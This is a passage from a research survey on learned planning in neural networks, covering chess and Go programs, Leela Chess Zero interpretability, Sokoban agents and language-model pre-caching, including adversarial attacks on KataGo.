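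The network's choice of moves depended more on the type of position. It solved 58.8 per cent of ordinary puzzles completely and 54.7 per cent of unfamiliar ones. In positions from normal play, it agreed with Stockfish's first choice 56 per cent of the time, but this fell to about 30 per cent when the board had too many pieces of one type, and to 2 per cent on the boards full of knights. Agreement is a poor measure when one side has several extra pieces, because many moves may win. Puzzles have one clearly best move, so the small drop in puzzle performance is better evidence that some of the network's tactical skill carries over to unfamiliar positions. Either look-ahead or general tactical patterns could explain this.

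The drop was larger in whole games. In standard chess, the network rated 115 points above Stockfish at skill level 2, a weakened setting. In Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, it rated 124 points below the same opponent, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for each side. Stockfish chooses its moves by search in both games, while the network seems to depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces.

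On Lichess, the same network's rating hardly changed, from 1,550 in standard chess to 1,571 in Chess960. These ratings come from separate pools, but its rank also changed little, from ahead of 48.5 per cent of players in standard chess to ahead of 42.9 per cent in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people lose strength in Chess960 because they too rely on patterns and memorised openings.

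The researchers also tested Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network came last, behind even the weakest search program. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, probably because capturing pieces helps in both Horde and standard chess. Its input did not indicate that the goal had changed, so a planner trained on standard chess would also have pursued the wrong goal.

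### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues looked for failures by training an opponent, or adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. Their first adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's network without search. It claims a small corner and scatters stones through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo's network then passes, apparently because it predicts a win. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and under the computer scoring rules the scattered stones keep KataGo's territory from counting.

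Here the loss is only two moves away, and a little search prevents it. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent when KataGo ran eight simulations per move. An improved adversary that modelled KataGo's search exactly still won 88 per cent of games at eight simulations, but only 8 per cent at 16. Neither adversary could exploit KataGo at 32 or more. This failure would be expected from a network that relies on heuristics. A network that looked ahead to the result of passing should not have passed, unless it miscounted the score.

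The second adversary exploits a deeper problem. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, 82 per cent at a million and 72 per cent at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million simulations can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

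A Go expert among the researchers learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap.

KataGo with search is a planner by any definition, so this failure cannot show that a system doesn't plan. The search uses the network to evaluate positions and suggest which moves to examine. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, most lines of play will look winning and the search will repeat the mistake, unless it follows those lines all the way to the capture.

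The network typically put KataGo's chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate then dropped suddenly, often just one move before the capture. A network that looked even a few moves ahead in these positions should have lowered its estimate sooner.

KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for larger groups. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it passes information between neighbouring points. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A new adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations per move, using the same kind of ring. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause, but a transformer could learn the same faulty rule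 if that rule rarely lost it games in self-play.

Training on examples did not fix the problem either. KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from ring positions, and the original adversary stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that used a larger ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. They also ran nine rounds of attack and defence, after which KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42 per cent of its games to the last one, again at 65,536 simulations. A separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so how much search helps depends on the attack.

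The new attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. These details matter little to a human defender, and an amateur can learn the general idea. The networks seem to have learned a separate defence for each variation, which is what one would expect if they rely on a collection of heuristics. Since ordinary self-play rarely produces these rings, the networks might still look ahead in more familiar positions.

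## Looking inside a chess network distilled from tree search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Researchers can remove the search and study the policy network alone, which is the most direct test of whether a network trained to copy tree search learns to look ahead. Jenner and colleagues chose a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, trained on the recorded results of searches that an earlier Leela network had guided.

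### A separate record for each square

Leela's network processes the 64 squares of the board the way a language model processes the words of a text. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, and every layer updates all 64 lists. Attention heads carry information between any two squares, in either direction.

The network scores each move using only two of these lists, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square where it lands. Any information that favors a knight move to g6 must therefore reach one of those two lists by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves in the lists for those moves' squares. If so, when the network uses information about a rook move to h4 two turns from now, the numbers stored for h4 should affect which move it chooses now.

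The network normally receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Inventing a plausible history for every altered board would have been difficult, so the researchers first trained the network a little further, until it played equally well without the history.

### How 900,000 puzzles became 22,500

The puzzles came from Lichess, a chess website that extracts them from human games. At each of the player's turns, only one move keeps the win. All the studies in this section count each side's turn as one move, so the shortest lines have three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

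Jenner and colleagues used a second Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters, to find puzzles that simple heuristics would not solve. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- The small network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent.
- The large network gave each of them at least 50 per cent. If it had chosen a wrong move, nobody would know which line to look for inside it.
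- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so the reply was fairly obvious and the third move was predictable in principle.

Only one puzzle in 40 passed the selection. The results therefore cover positions chosen because look-ahead seemed likely there, and they don't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The figure was 47 per cent before the selection.

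Activation patching also needs an altered version of each position. For a typical board, a program generated a few hundred candidates, each of which added a pawn, removed a pawn or moved some other piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate only if the large network's probability for the original best move fell below 10 per cent.

The researchers measured such changes as differences in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a move with probability p. The program rejected any change that lowered the small network's log-odds for the move by more than 0.2, equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent to 45. It also rejected changes that clearly improved the player's position, because these often just created a better move, such as capturing an exposed queen. It then chose the remaining candidate that altered the small network's move probabilities least.

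### One puzzle through the layers

In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The altered board differs from the original only on h6.

When the researchers patched one square at a time, the most important square changed from layer to layer. In the early layers it was h6, the only square that differed between the two inputs. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers it was g6, which the network uses to calculate its score for the knight move. Damaging the information on h4 in the middle layers made the network much less likely to choose the knight move, even though the final calculation of that move's score does not use h4.

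The same sequence appeared in the average over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. For comparison, the researchers excluded the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, and found the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Patching that square lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take 50 per cent down to 37. This comparison is demanding because the square was chosen in each puzzle for having the largest effect.

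The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

Another experiment makes it less likely that h4 matters only as a feature of the present position. That could happen if the rook can already go there and the network marks the square as dangerous without considering what happens after the pawn captures. Of the network's 360 attention heads, 22 mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 mostly connect squares a bishop's move apart, and 29 mostly connect squares a rook's move apart. If the network works out what a rook would do from h4, the rook heads should carry information from h4 to other squares.

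The researchers looked at the attention heads for the piece that would make the third move, and blocked information leaving that move's target square in those heads. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move itself. In 60 per cent of the puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the log-odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or a random square had little effect. The network's choice of first move therefore depends on what a piece would do after a later move, not just on where it could go.

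### Information about the later move reaches the earlier one

The information on h4 still has to influence the knight move to g6. When the researchers patched the attention heads one by one, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that controls how much information passes from one to the other, so L12H12 has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest weight connected the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the knight puzzle, this is the link from h4 to g6.

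Setting that one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights the network computes, lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the head to zero together had a much smaller effect. This also fits the patching results, in which the important square was the third move's up to about layer 11 and the first move's after layer 12.

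In most puzzles, however, removing the link had a smaller effect, so the network must have other routes to its move or other reasons for choosing it. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, the other 4,095 weights mattered more than the link. L12H12 may be partly specialised for sacrifices.

The third finding came from a probe that was given the first move's target square and scored every square on the board as a possible target for the third move. Its calculation was modelled on the one in L12H12. After layer 12, it picked the right square in 92 per cent of puzzles that it had not trained on. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights. The choice of puzzles helped make high accuracy possible, because the researchers kept only those that the network solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious.

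### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, counting the one about to be played. In 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines, probes became less accurate as the moves became more distant, and for the seventh move they were only slightly more accurate than probes on a random network. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the network's limit.

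The strength of look-ahead also depended on which squares the moves landed on. Patching the square of a later move had the most effect when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player then moved somewhere else. It had less effect when three successive moves went to three different squares, and the least when the player's later move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The same order held for moves one to three and three to five, and roughly for five to seven. This suggests that the network reuses part of one mechanism to look ahead at different distances.

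Other parts of the mechanism are more specialised. Head L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more in lines that don't. A tree search would run the same procedure in both cases. The network instead seems to have learned several look-ahead methods for different kinds of position, so its skill in one kind may not carry over to another.

Cruz also asked whether the network follows more than one line. This required puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and predicted the continuation after either with fairly high confidence. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, and the best line could not end in checkmate. About 600 of four million Lichess puzzles qualified.

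In these puzzles, disrupting the first-move square of one line made the network more likely to choose the other line. Disrupting a line's third-move square often had the same effect. The network therefore holds information about later moves in both lines. L12H12 also seemed to handle the two lines separately, carrying information from each line's third move to that line's first move.

This is the best evidence in these studies that the network compares alternatives, but the comparison could be very simple. A policy network's probabilities must add up to one. Suppose moves A and B each have a probability of 50 per cent, and patching lowers B's score by 0.5. A's probability then rises to 62 per cent, even though A's score hasn't changed. The network could therefore score each line independently and compare them only when it turns the scores into probabilities. The test was also small, with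 36 to 111 puzzles in each group for which Cruz reports patching results.

Cruz also wanted to test the network on positions in which two different first moves both lead to checkmate on the player's next turn. The Lichess collection seemed to have none, so Cruz composed some by hand. Even in fairly simple ones, the network sometimes played neither mate. A general search three moves deep would have found them. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

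### Right answers that disappear before the output

Cruz noticed that L12H12 could carry information along the winning line even when the network chose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied such failures systematically in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026).

The researchers used the logit lens, which shows what move a network would choose if it stopped early. They switched off every layer after a chosen point and applied the policy output to the activations at that point. This gave them a full set of move probabilities for each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. When these partial networks played one another, their ratings rose from 351 before the first layer to 1,117 after layer 11. The last three layers raised the rating to 2,268, a larger gain than the first twelve layers produced together.

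In some puzzles, the correct move appeared in the middle of the network but was gone by the end. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, alongside 23,601 that the network solved, using almost the same selection rules as the earlier study. They also required the network to give each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50 per cent after the correct first move, so in the forgotten puzzles it could find all of the player's moves except the first.

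In one forgotten puzzle, the player can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and then force checkmate on the next turn. Every other move loses. The network's probability for the capture changed as follows:

| After layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the winning move | 46% | 66% | 59% | 88% | 31% | 6% |

The network also has a value output, which estimates the chance of winning. It gave the player a 1.4 per cent chance before the queen capture and a 99.8 per cent chance after it. Checking the value after each legal move would have found the win.

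The early layers probably favoured the correct move because of a crude preference for captures rather than look-ahead, since four different queen captures shared 98 per cent of the probability after layer 0. But look-ahead did contribute to the move's final probability, which fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent when the researchers cut the link between the third and first moves in attention head L12H12.

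Look-ahead also seemed to work in the other forgotten puzzles. Patching produced the same sequence of important squares as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes found the third move's target in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. Cutting the link in L12H12 lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases, as it had in the earlier study.

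These results cover the whole collection and don't show that look-ahead found the answer in every puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues also examined forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the link removed the move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them. In the rest, another route or a heuristic was enough to keep it there.

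### A learned preference for safe moves

In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. The network usually plays a quiet move instead, one that neither captures nor gives check. In 63 per cent of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step but lost first place in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of the player's king and the opponent's threats, to describe which moves each layer favoured. They calculated how much each legal move would change a term, then averaged these changes, weighting each move by the probability the layer gave it. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king or reduced the opponent's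 threats.

The researchers tested whether this shift causes the failures by steering the network, that is, adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs. The vector, which they calculated from ordinary positions instead of puzzles, made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They used a general set of 10,000 puzzles to choose where to add the vector and how strongly. Steering worked best after layer 13, just before the final layer. It raised the share of the general set that the network solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. With the vector added at the same layer and strength, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

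Some of this gain may come from making bold moves more likely, whether or not the network had found the solution. Checks and sacrifices are the right move far more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions. In the general set, the network with steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles for which the logit lens had shown no solution at any layer.

But random vectors helped much less, so an arbitrary disturbance wouldn't produce the same effect. Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether their safety terms were standing in for captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explained only part of the effect. When they steered at layer 2, about three-quarters of the gain in the right move's log-odds appeared only in the final layer, as one would expect if steering mainly weakens that layer's preference for safety. There is good evidence that this preference causes many of the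 failures, though the 71.7 per cent probably includes some puzzles that the network solved for other reasons.

### Why the training target is not to blame

A student network can also fail a puzzle because it copies its teacher faithfully. Leela's network is trained to match the visit counts of a search. If searches in these positions had mostly explored safe moves, the network would have matched its training target by preferring those moves.

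Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search from Leela's training procedure on every forgotten puzzle, with its original settings. On average, 93.1 per cent of the visits went to the winning move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. A student that matched this target would have solved nearly all of them. The searches that produced the real training data used an earlier network and might have divided their visits differently, but the result is one-sided enough to leave a lot of room for such differences.

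These positions probably never occurred in training, so training didn't correct the network's mistakes on them. On the solved puzzles, the output after layer 13 was closer to the search's target than the final output in only 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 77.5 per cent on the forgotten puzzles. The final layer seems to have learned a preference that usually improves the match with the search, and to apply it even where it makes the match worse.

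The full program can correct the mistake by searching, though the network's preference slows this down. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the program found the right first move.

| Maximum positions searched | Using the final layer's policy | Using the policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 44% |
| 8 | 54% | 75% |
| 32 | 78% | 86% |
| 128 | 92% | 95% |
| 2,048 | 99% | 99% |

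A network can therefore contain an algorithm that does not determine its output. A researcher who tested only the moves would have counted these 8,648 failures as evidence that the network cannot look far enough ahead, while one who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have expected the network to play the winning moves. More generally, a network that copies a planner can learn both look-ahead and heuristics from the same training, and which of them determines its output may depend on how familiar the position is.

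### From following a line to searching

Vendrov expected AlphaZero's policy network not to search, which he defined as evaluating candidates and returning the best. The Leela results count against the stronger view that such a network relies only on features of the current position, but they are less clear on whether it searches. The network follows short lines, uses the consequences of later moves, and can hold information about two lines at once, but learned planning also requires it to reject a line because of what it finds there.

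Another puzzle from Sandmann and colleagues shows what this might look like. The solution is a knight sacrifice that leads to mate. After layers 9 and 10, the network's first choice was a queen check on g1, which loses the queen. This move had nearly 50 per cent of the probability, but its share fell to 22 per cent after layer 11 and 3 per cent after layer 12. A rook move then became the first choice with 52 per cent, but in the output the knight sacrifice was first with 88 per cent.

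This could be a search that tries the check, finds that it loses the queen, and moves on to a better move. It could also be a series of heuristics, with early layers favouring checks and later layers detecting an undefended queen. Researchers could distinguish the two by blocking the information about the opponent's capture on g1 while leaving the rest of the position intact. If the network rejects the check because of that capture, the check should then remain the top-ranked move into later layers. None of the three studies ran this test.

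All three studies also examined networks from a single project, Leela. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes, but they did their steering and patching on the same network as Jenner and colleagues. The chess transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations has a similar design and strength, so it may look ahead too.

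## Looking inside puzzle-solving networks trained by reward

The chess studies left open whether a network drops a line of play because of what it finds there. Researchers have much clearer evidence that networks do this when they play the puzzle game Sokoban. These networks learned by reinforcement, from rewards for solving puzzles, rather than by copying a planner, so they can't show that copying produces planning. But they show what learned planning looks like inside a network. They are also relevant to the warning by Hubinger and colleagues that training might never reach a search algorithm through small improvements.

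### Sokoban and the recurrent network

In the version that Guez and colleagues used, the board is ten squares by ten, with walls around the edge, and the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It earns ten points for solving a level and one for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses one point for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every step.

The network has three layers, and each layer's memory holds a separate list of numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, it runs the three layers three times, for nine stages of computation. It has no built-in search procedure or simulator.

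Guez and colleagues expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time. After a billion steps of training on 900,000 levels, their network solved 99 per cent of new levels. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on training levels, while a smaller network that ran a single layer once per move did 33.5 points worse. The larger network's success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven boxes, three more than in training.

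To test the effect of extra time, the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of levels that an earlier agent had failed ten times in a row. The extra steps raised the success rate by about five per cent, but did not help a recurrent network whose memory had no separate place for each square.

A large collection of heuristics might still pass the first two tests. A feedforward network with about 25 times as many parameters and no memory between moves solved 96 per cent of new levels. The gain from waiting is harder to explain with heuristics, though it doesn't rule them out.

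### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained probes on a similar network. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts which way the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". The probes used only the numbers the network stores for that square, and they did far better than probes given only the picture of the board.

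When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, the network first marks out an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it changes which target a box will go to. In others, the network plans while walls appear and disappear, the kind of change that makes stored distances fail in the ring-shaped maze. These examples were selected, but the researchers also measured plans over 1,000 levels while the agent stood still for five steps. The plans matched the agent's later behaviour better as the wait went on.

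To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's memory at each square on the short route, and the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. In the third layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of levels, compared with 27.8 per cent for random vectors of similar size. A similar change to the plan for a box made the agent push it the long way in 80.6 per cent of levels, compared with 4.1 per cent for random vectors. In the examples they show, the rest of the plan also changed to fit the new route, so the intervention did more than force a single move.

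In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and measured how far ahead it plans. A probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution in the training levels takes 30 steps, and the look-ahead that researchers have found in Leela's chess network reaches about seven moves.

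### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, even though it loses points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. They argue that the loops give the network time to finish its plan.

Their best evidence comes from making the agent stand still when it was about to start a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then spent at least the next 30 steps making the same moves it would have made after the loop. The walking itself therefore mattered little in those levels.

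The researchers also compared plans during loops with plans at the same point in other levels, using the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted pushes that are right with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts. Plans scored 51 per cent at the start of a loop, compared with 68 per cent in the other levels, and improved more than 50 per cent faster per step. Finally, the researchers retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The agent then stood still more often, but the total time it spent waiting or looping stayed about the same.

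So training seems to have favoured the delay, though the delay may not be deliberate. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop did poorly, with an F1 score of 31 per cent, so the agent may just wander when its plan is too incomplete to support a push.

The extra time seems to stop the agent from pushing boxes too soon. In levels that the agent solved only when given six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. The benefit of waiting appeared mostly in the first 70 million training steps. It then grew somewhat on hard levels but later declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network learned better heuristics for the medium levels. If so, even a network that plans may come to rely less on planning where its heuristics are good enough.

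### Boards larger than any in training

The last part of the network accepts only a ten-by-ten board, but the recurrent layers can run on a board of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last part with small probes that read the next move from the third layer. The modified network plays worse because the probes choose the same move as the original network only 77.9 per cent of the time on medium levels.

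On a public collection of puzzles, the modified network solved 221 of the 486 that fit within ten by ten, and 64 of the 484 that were both wider and taller than that. Some of the solved puzzles had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. The network solved one large puzzle only after standing still for 128 steps.

It also failed on some puzzles that look easy, such as zig-zag levels, where one long corridor winds back and forth across the board. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, no matter how long it waited. The next study found the cause of this failure.

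### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan can be read without a probe. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, each holding one number per square. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will later move right. Other channels do the same for the other directions and for the agent's own steps. The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

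Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for one box to cross a square now and another box to cross it later in a different direction.

The following example, adapted from the paper, shows how the network builds a route. A box at B must reach the target at T. The middle is solid wall, and the player can walk all the way round the outside.

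```
B → · → ·
↓       ↓
·       ·
↓       ↓
· → · → T
```

First, the network marks likely pushes next to the box and next to the target. It then extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The weights that extend the marks encode where a push would take the box. For example, a mark for "right" on one square strengthens "right" on the next square along. The connections for turns are weaker, so the route usually continues straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop the route from running into the walls.

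Both routes now have marks, and at B the channels for "down" and "right" are both active. Each channel suppresses the other, so if one is slightly stronger, the other soon becomes inactive. When the researchers cut the suppressing connections, both routes stayed active.

The same weights can also remove a route from the plan. On one large level, the network planned backwards from the target and extended its plan along one branch of a junction until it reached a wall. The negative number at the wall then spread back along that branch and weakened it. The other branch replaced it and reached the box. When the researchers made the number at the wall positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the square positive prevented the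 weakening in 85 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 49 per cent in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other functions.

This method resembles the square-by-square maze search described earlier, except that the network starts from both ends. It also explains the pacing, because the two parts of a long route take several moves to meet. On a 20 by 20 board, the marks reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four moves.

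The zig-zag failures have a similar explanation. The marks fade as a route gets longer, because routes on the training boards were never very long. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the marks by 1.2, the network solved zig-zags of up to 25 by 25 with no further training. The network therefore already had a method that worked for longer routes, but was limited by the strength of the signal. Larger multipliers could make the marks unstable and trap the plan in a loop.

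### Planning or multi-step heuristics?

An early version of the paper that reported the pacing said the network's behaviour strongly suggested a search, but that heuristics that take several steps to compute could not be ruled out. The paper gave good evidence that the network stores a plan and acts on it, but no evidence of two plans stored at once or of anything that could decide between them.

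The path channels resolve much of this. Two routes can be active together, the network has a mechanism for choosing between them, and it rejects a blocked route because of what it detects further along that route. This meets the definition of learned planning used here, at least for the route of a single box. In the wall test, the researchers changed the reason for rejecting a route and the rejection stopped, which is the kind of evidence still missing for the chess network.

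However, the network doesn't evaluate routes by adding up their costs. In one test, the researchers gave it two half-built routes, one of 13 squares and one of seven, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one, but when they left the longer route three squares short, it chose the shorter one. It normally takes short routes only because they join up first. The researchers call the network a mesa-optimiser, a claim that requires treating the strength of the marks as an internal objective. That seems reasonable for reaching targets and avoiding walls, but the marks don't represent the cost of each step.

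The researchers also can't say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. This is an important part of Sokoban, which is hard largely because boxes get in each other's way. Sometimes a small and apparently irrelevant change to the board alters which plan the network picks. Heuristics may explain some of this. The researchers found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, but all had the same design and played the same game. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a feedforward network that plays Sokoban and in a recurrent one that plays a version of *Pac-Man*.

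The mutual suppression between channels formed within the first 19 million of two billion training steps. Small improvements can therefore lead to a working planner, at least in a network whose layout matches the board. This also fits Vendrov's view, because these levels are program-generated, much like the random mazes where he expected search.

### Whether a student would learn the same method

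Reward and imitation encourage different behavior in a network, including whether it paces. An agent trained by reward may move in loops for a few steps if this helps it avoid a fatal push. An efficient solver's solutions contain no loops, so a student that copied them would have a higher loss whenever it gave a looping move much probability. The student would have to commit to its first push before it had time to work out a long route, and might learn a rougher rule for those early moves instead. The designers could avoid this by letting the student stand still before each level during training.

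Imitation also makes memorising easier. When Guez and colleagues trained networks by reward on only 1,000 levels, the networks solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on more levels did. The researchers think this is because an agent has to find a solution by chance before it can learn from it. A network that imitates a planner is given every solution, so it can fit a small set of levels without learning a general method.

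Guez and colleagues also trained the same networks by imitation, on the moves of an expert policy. When trained on small sets of levels, the larger and smaller networks made similar numbers of errors on those levels, but the larger one predicted the expert's moves better on new levels. The larger recurrent network's advantage therefore carries over to imitation. But they compared only accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the networks trained by imitation formed and revised routes.

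A direct test would train three copies of the recurrent network on the same levels, one by reward, one on a solver's moves, and one on the moves of the reward-trained agent. Researchers would compare copies that solve equal shares of new levels, because a level often has several good solutions and a copy trained on the solver's moves may choose different moves without being wrong. They would look for path channels in each copy and measure how much it gains from standing still. They would make the number at a wall positive and check whether the network keeps the blocked route.

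The third copy, trained on the reward-trained agent's moves, would be the fairest test of Krueger's argument. A solver may run a search that the student's network cannot carry out, so failing to copy it would be weak evidence. But the network is known to be able to run the agent's method, because the agent has the same design. If the student matched the agent's moves in training and still relied on heuristics, then copying a planner would not be enough to produce one, even when the student's network can run the planner's method.

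## Language models trained on what planners write and do

Language models learn by imitation on a far larger scale than any of the puzzle-solving networks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, given the tokens before it. People wrote most of this text, usually with a goal in mind. Pretraining is therefore behavioural cloning in which people are the teachers and tokens are the actions.

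Finished text mostly records the writer's conclusions. A published proof, for example, may begin by setting δ = ε/3. The author chose 3 because three error terms later in the proof must add up to less than ε, and probably worked this out on scrap paper. To predict the 3, a student has to anticipate the rest of the proof or recognise a common pattern. A wrong guess does little to raise its loss, because training supplies the correct 3 before the student predicts the next token, as in the path-star task. Some text does record deliberation, such as annotated chess games and arguments on forums, but writers usually delete the attempts that failed.

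### Preparing for later tokens

Next-token training can lead a model to prepare for later words, even though it scores each prediction separately. When a transformer predicts the twentieth token, its attention heads use the internal states it computed for the first nineteen. Training therefore adjusts the computation at the fifth token partly to reduce the loss at the twentieth.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which early states could help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the present token only because it will help with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever helps most with the present token also happens to help with later ones.

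To separate the two, they trained "myopic" networks, in which the loss on each token could change only the computation at that token's position. A myopic network can still use its earlier states, but it isn't trained to make those states useful for later tokens.

They first invented a task in which it helps to compute things in advance. At each position the network receives a random number x and usually just has to output it. Occasionally, when a signal appears, it must instead output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, but it can compute one sine at every position in advance and add them up when necessary. The ordinary network learned to do this even when only one position in a hundred required the sum, so that about 90 per cent of the stored sines were never useful. Its loss was 0.10, compared with 1.10 for the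 myopic network and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero.

On real text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's design from scratch. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a network that could read only the current token reached 5.33. Access to earlier tokens therefore lowered the ordinary network's loss by 2.05, and the myopic network achieved 94 per cent of that reduction. Another network, trained only for accuracy on the present token but using earlier states from the ordinary network, had a loss only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's. So the ordinary network gives up very little accuracy on the present token for the sake of later ones.

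The gap grew in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the researchers started these larger models from pretrained versions, and all the training sequences were only 64 tokens long, too short for a distant goal to matter much.

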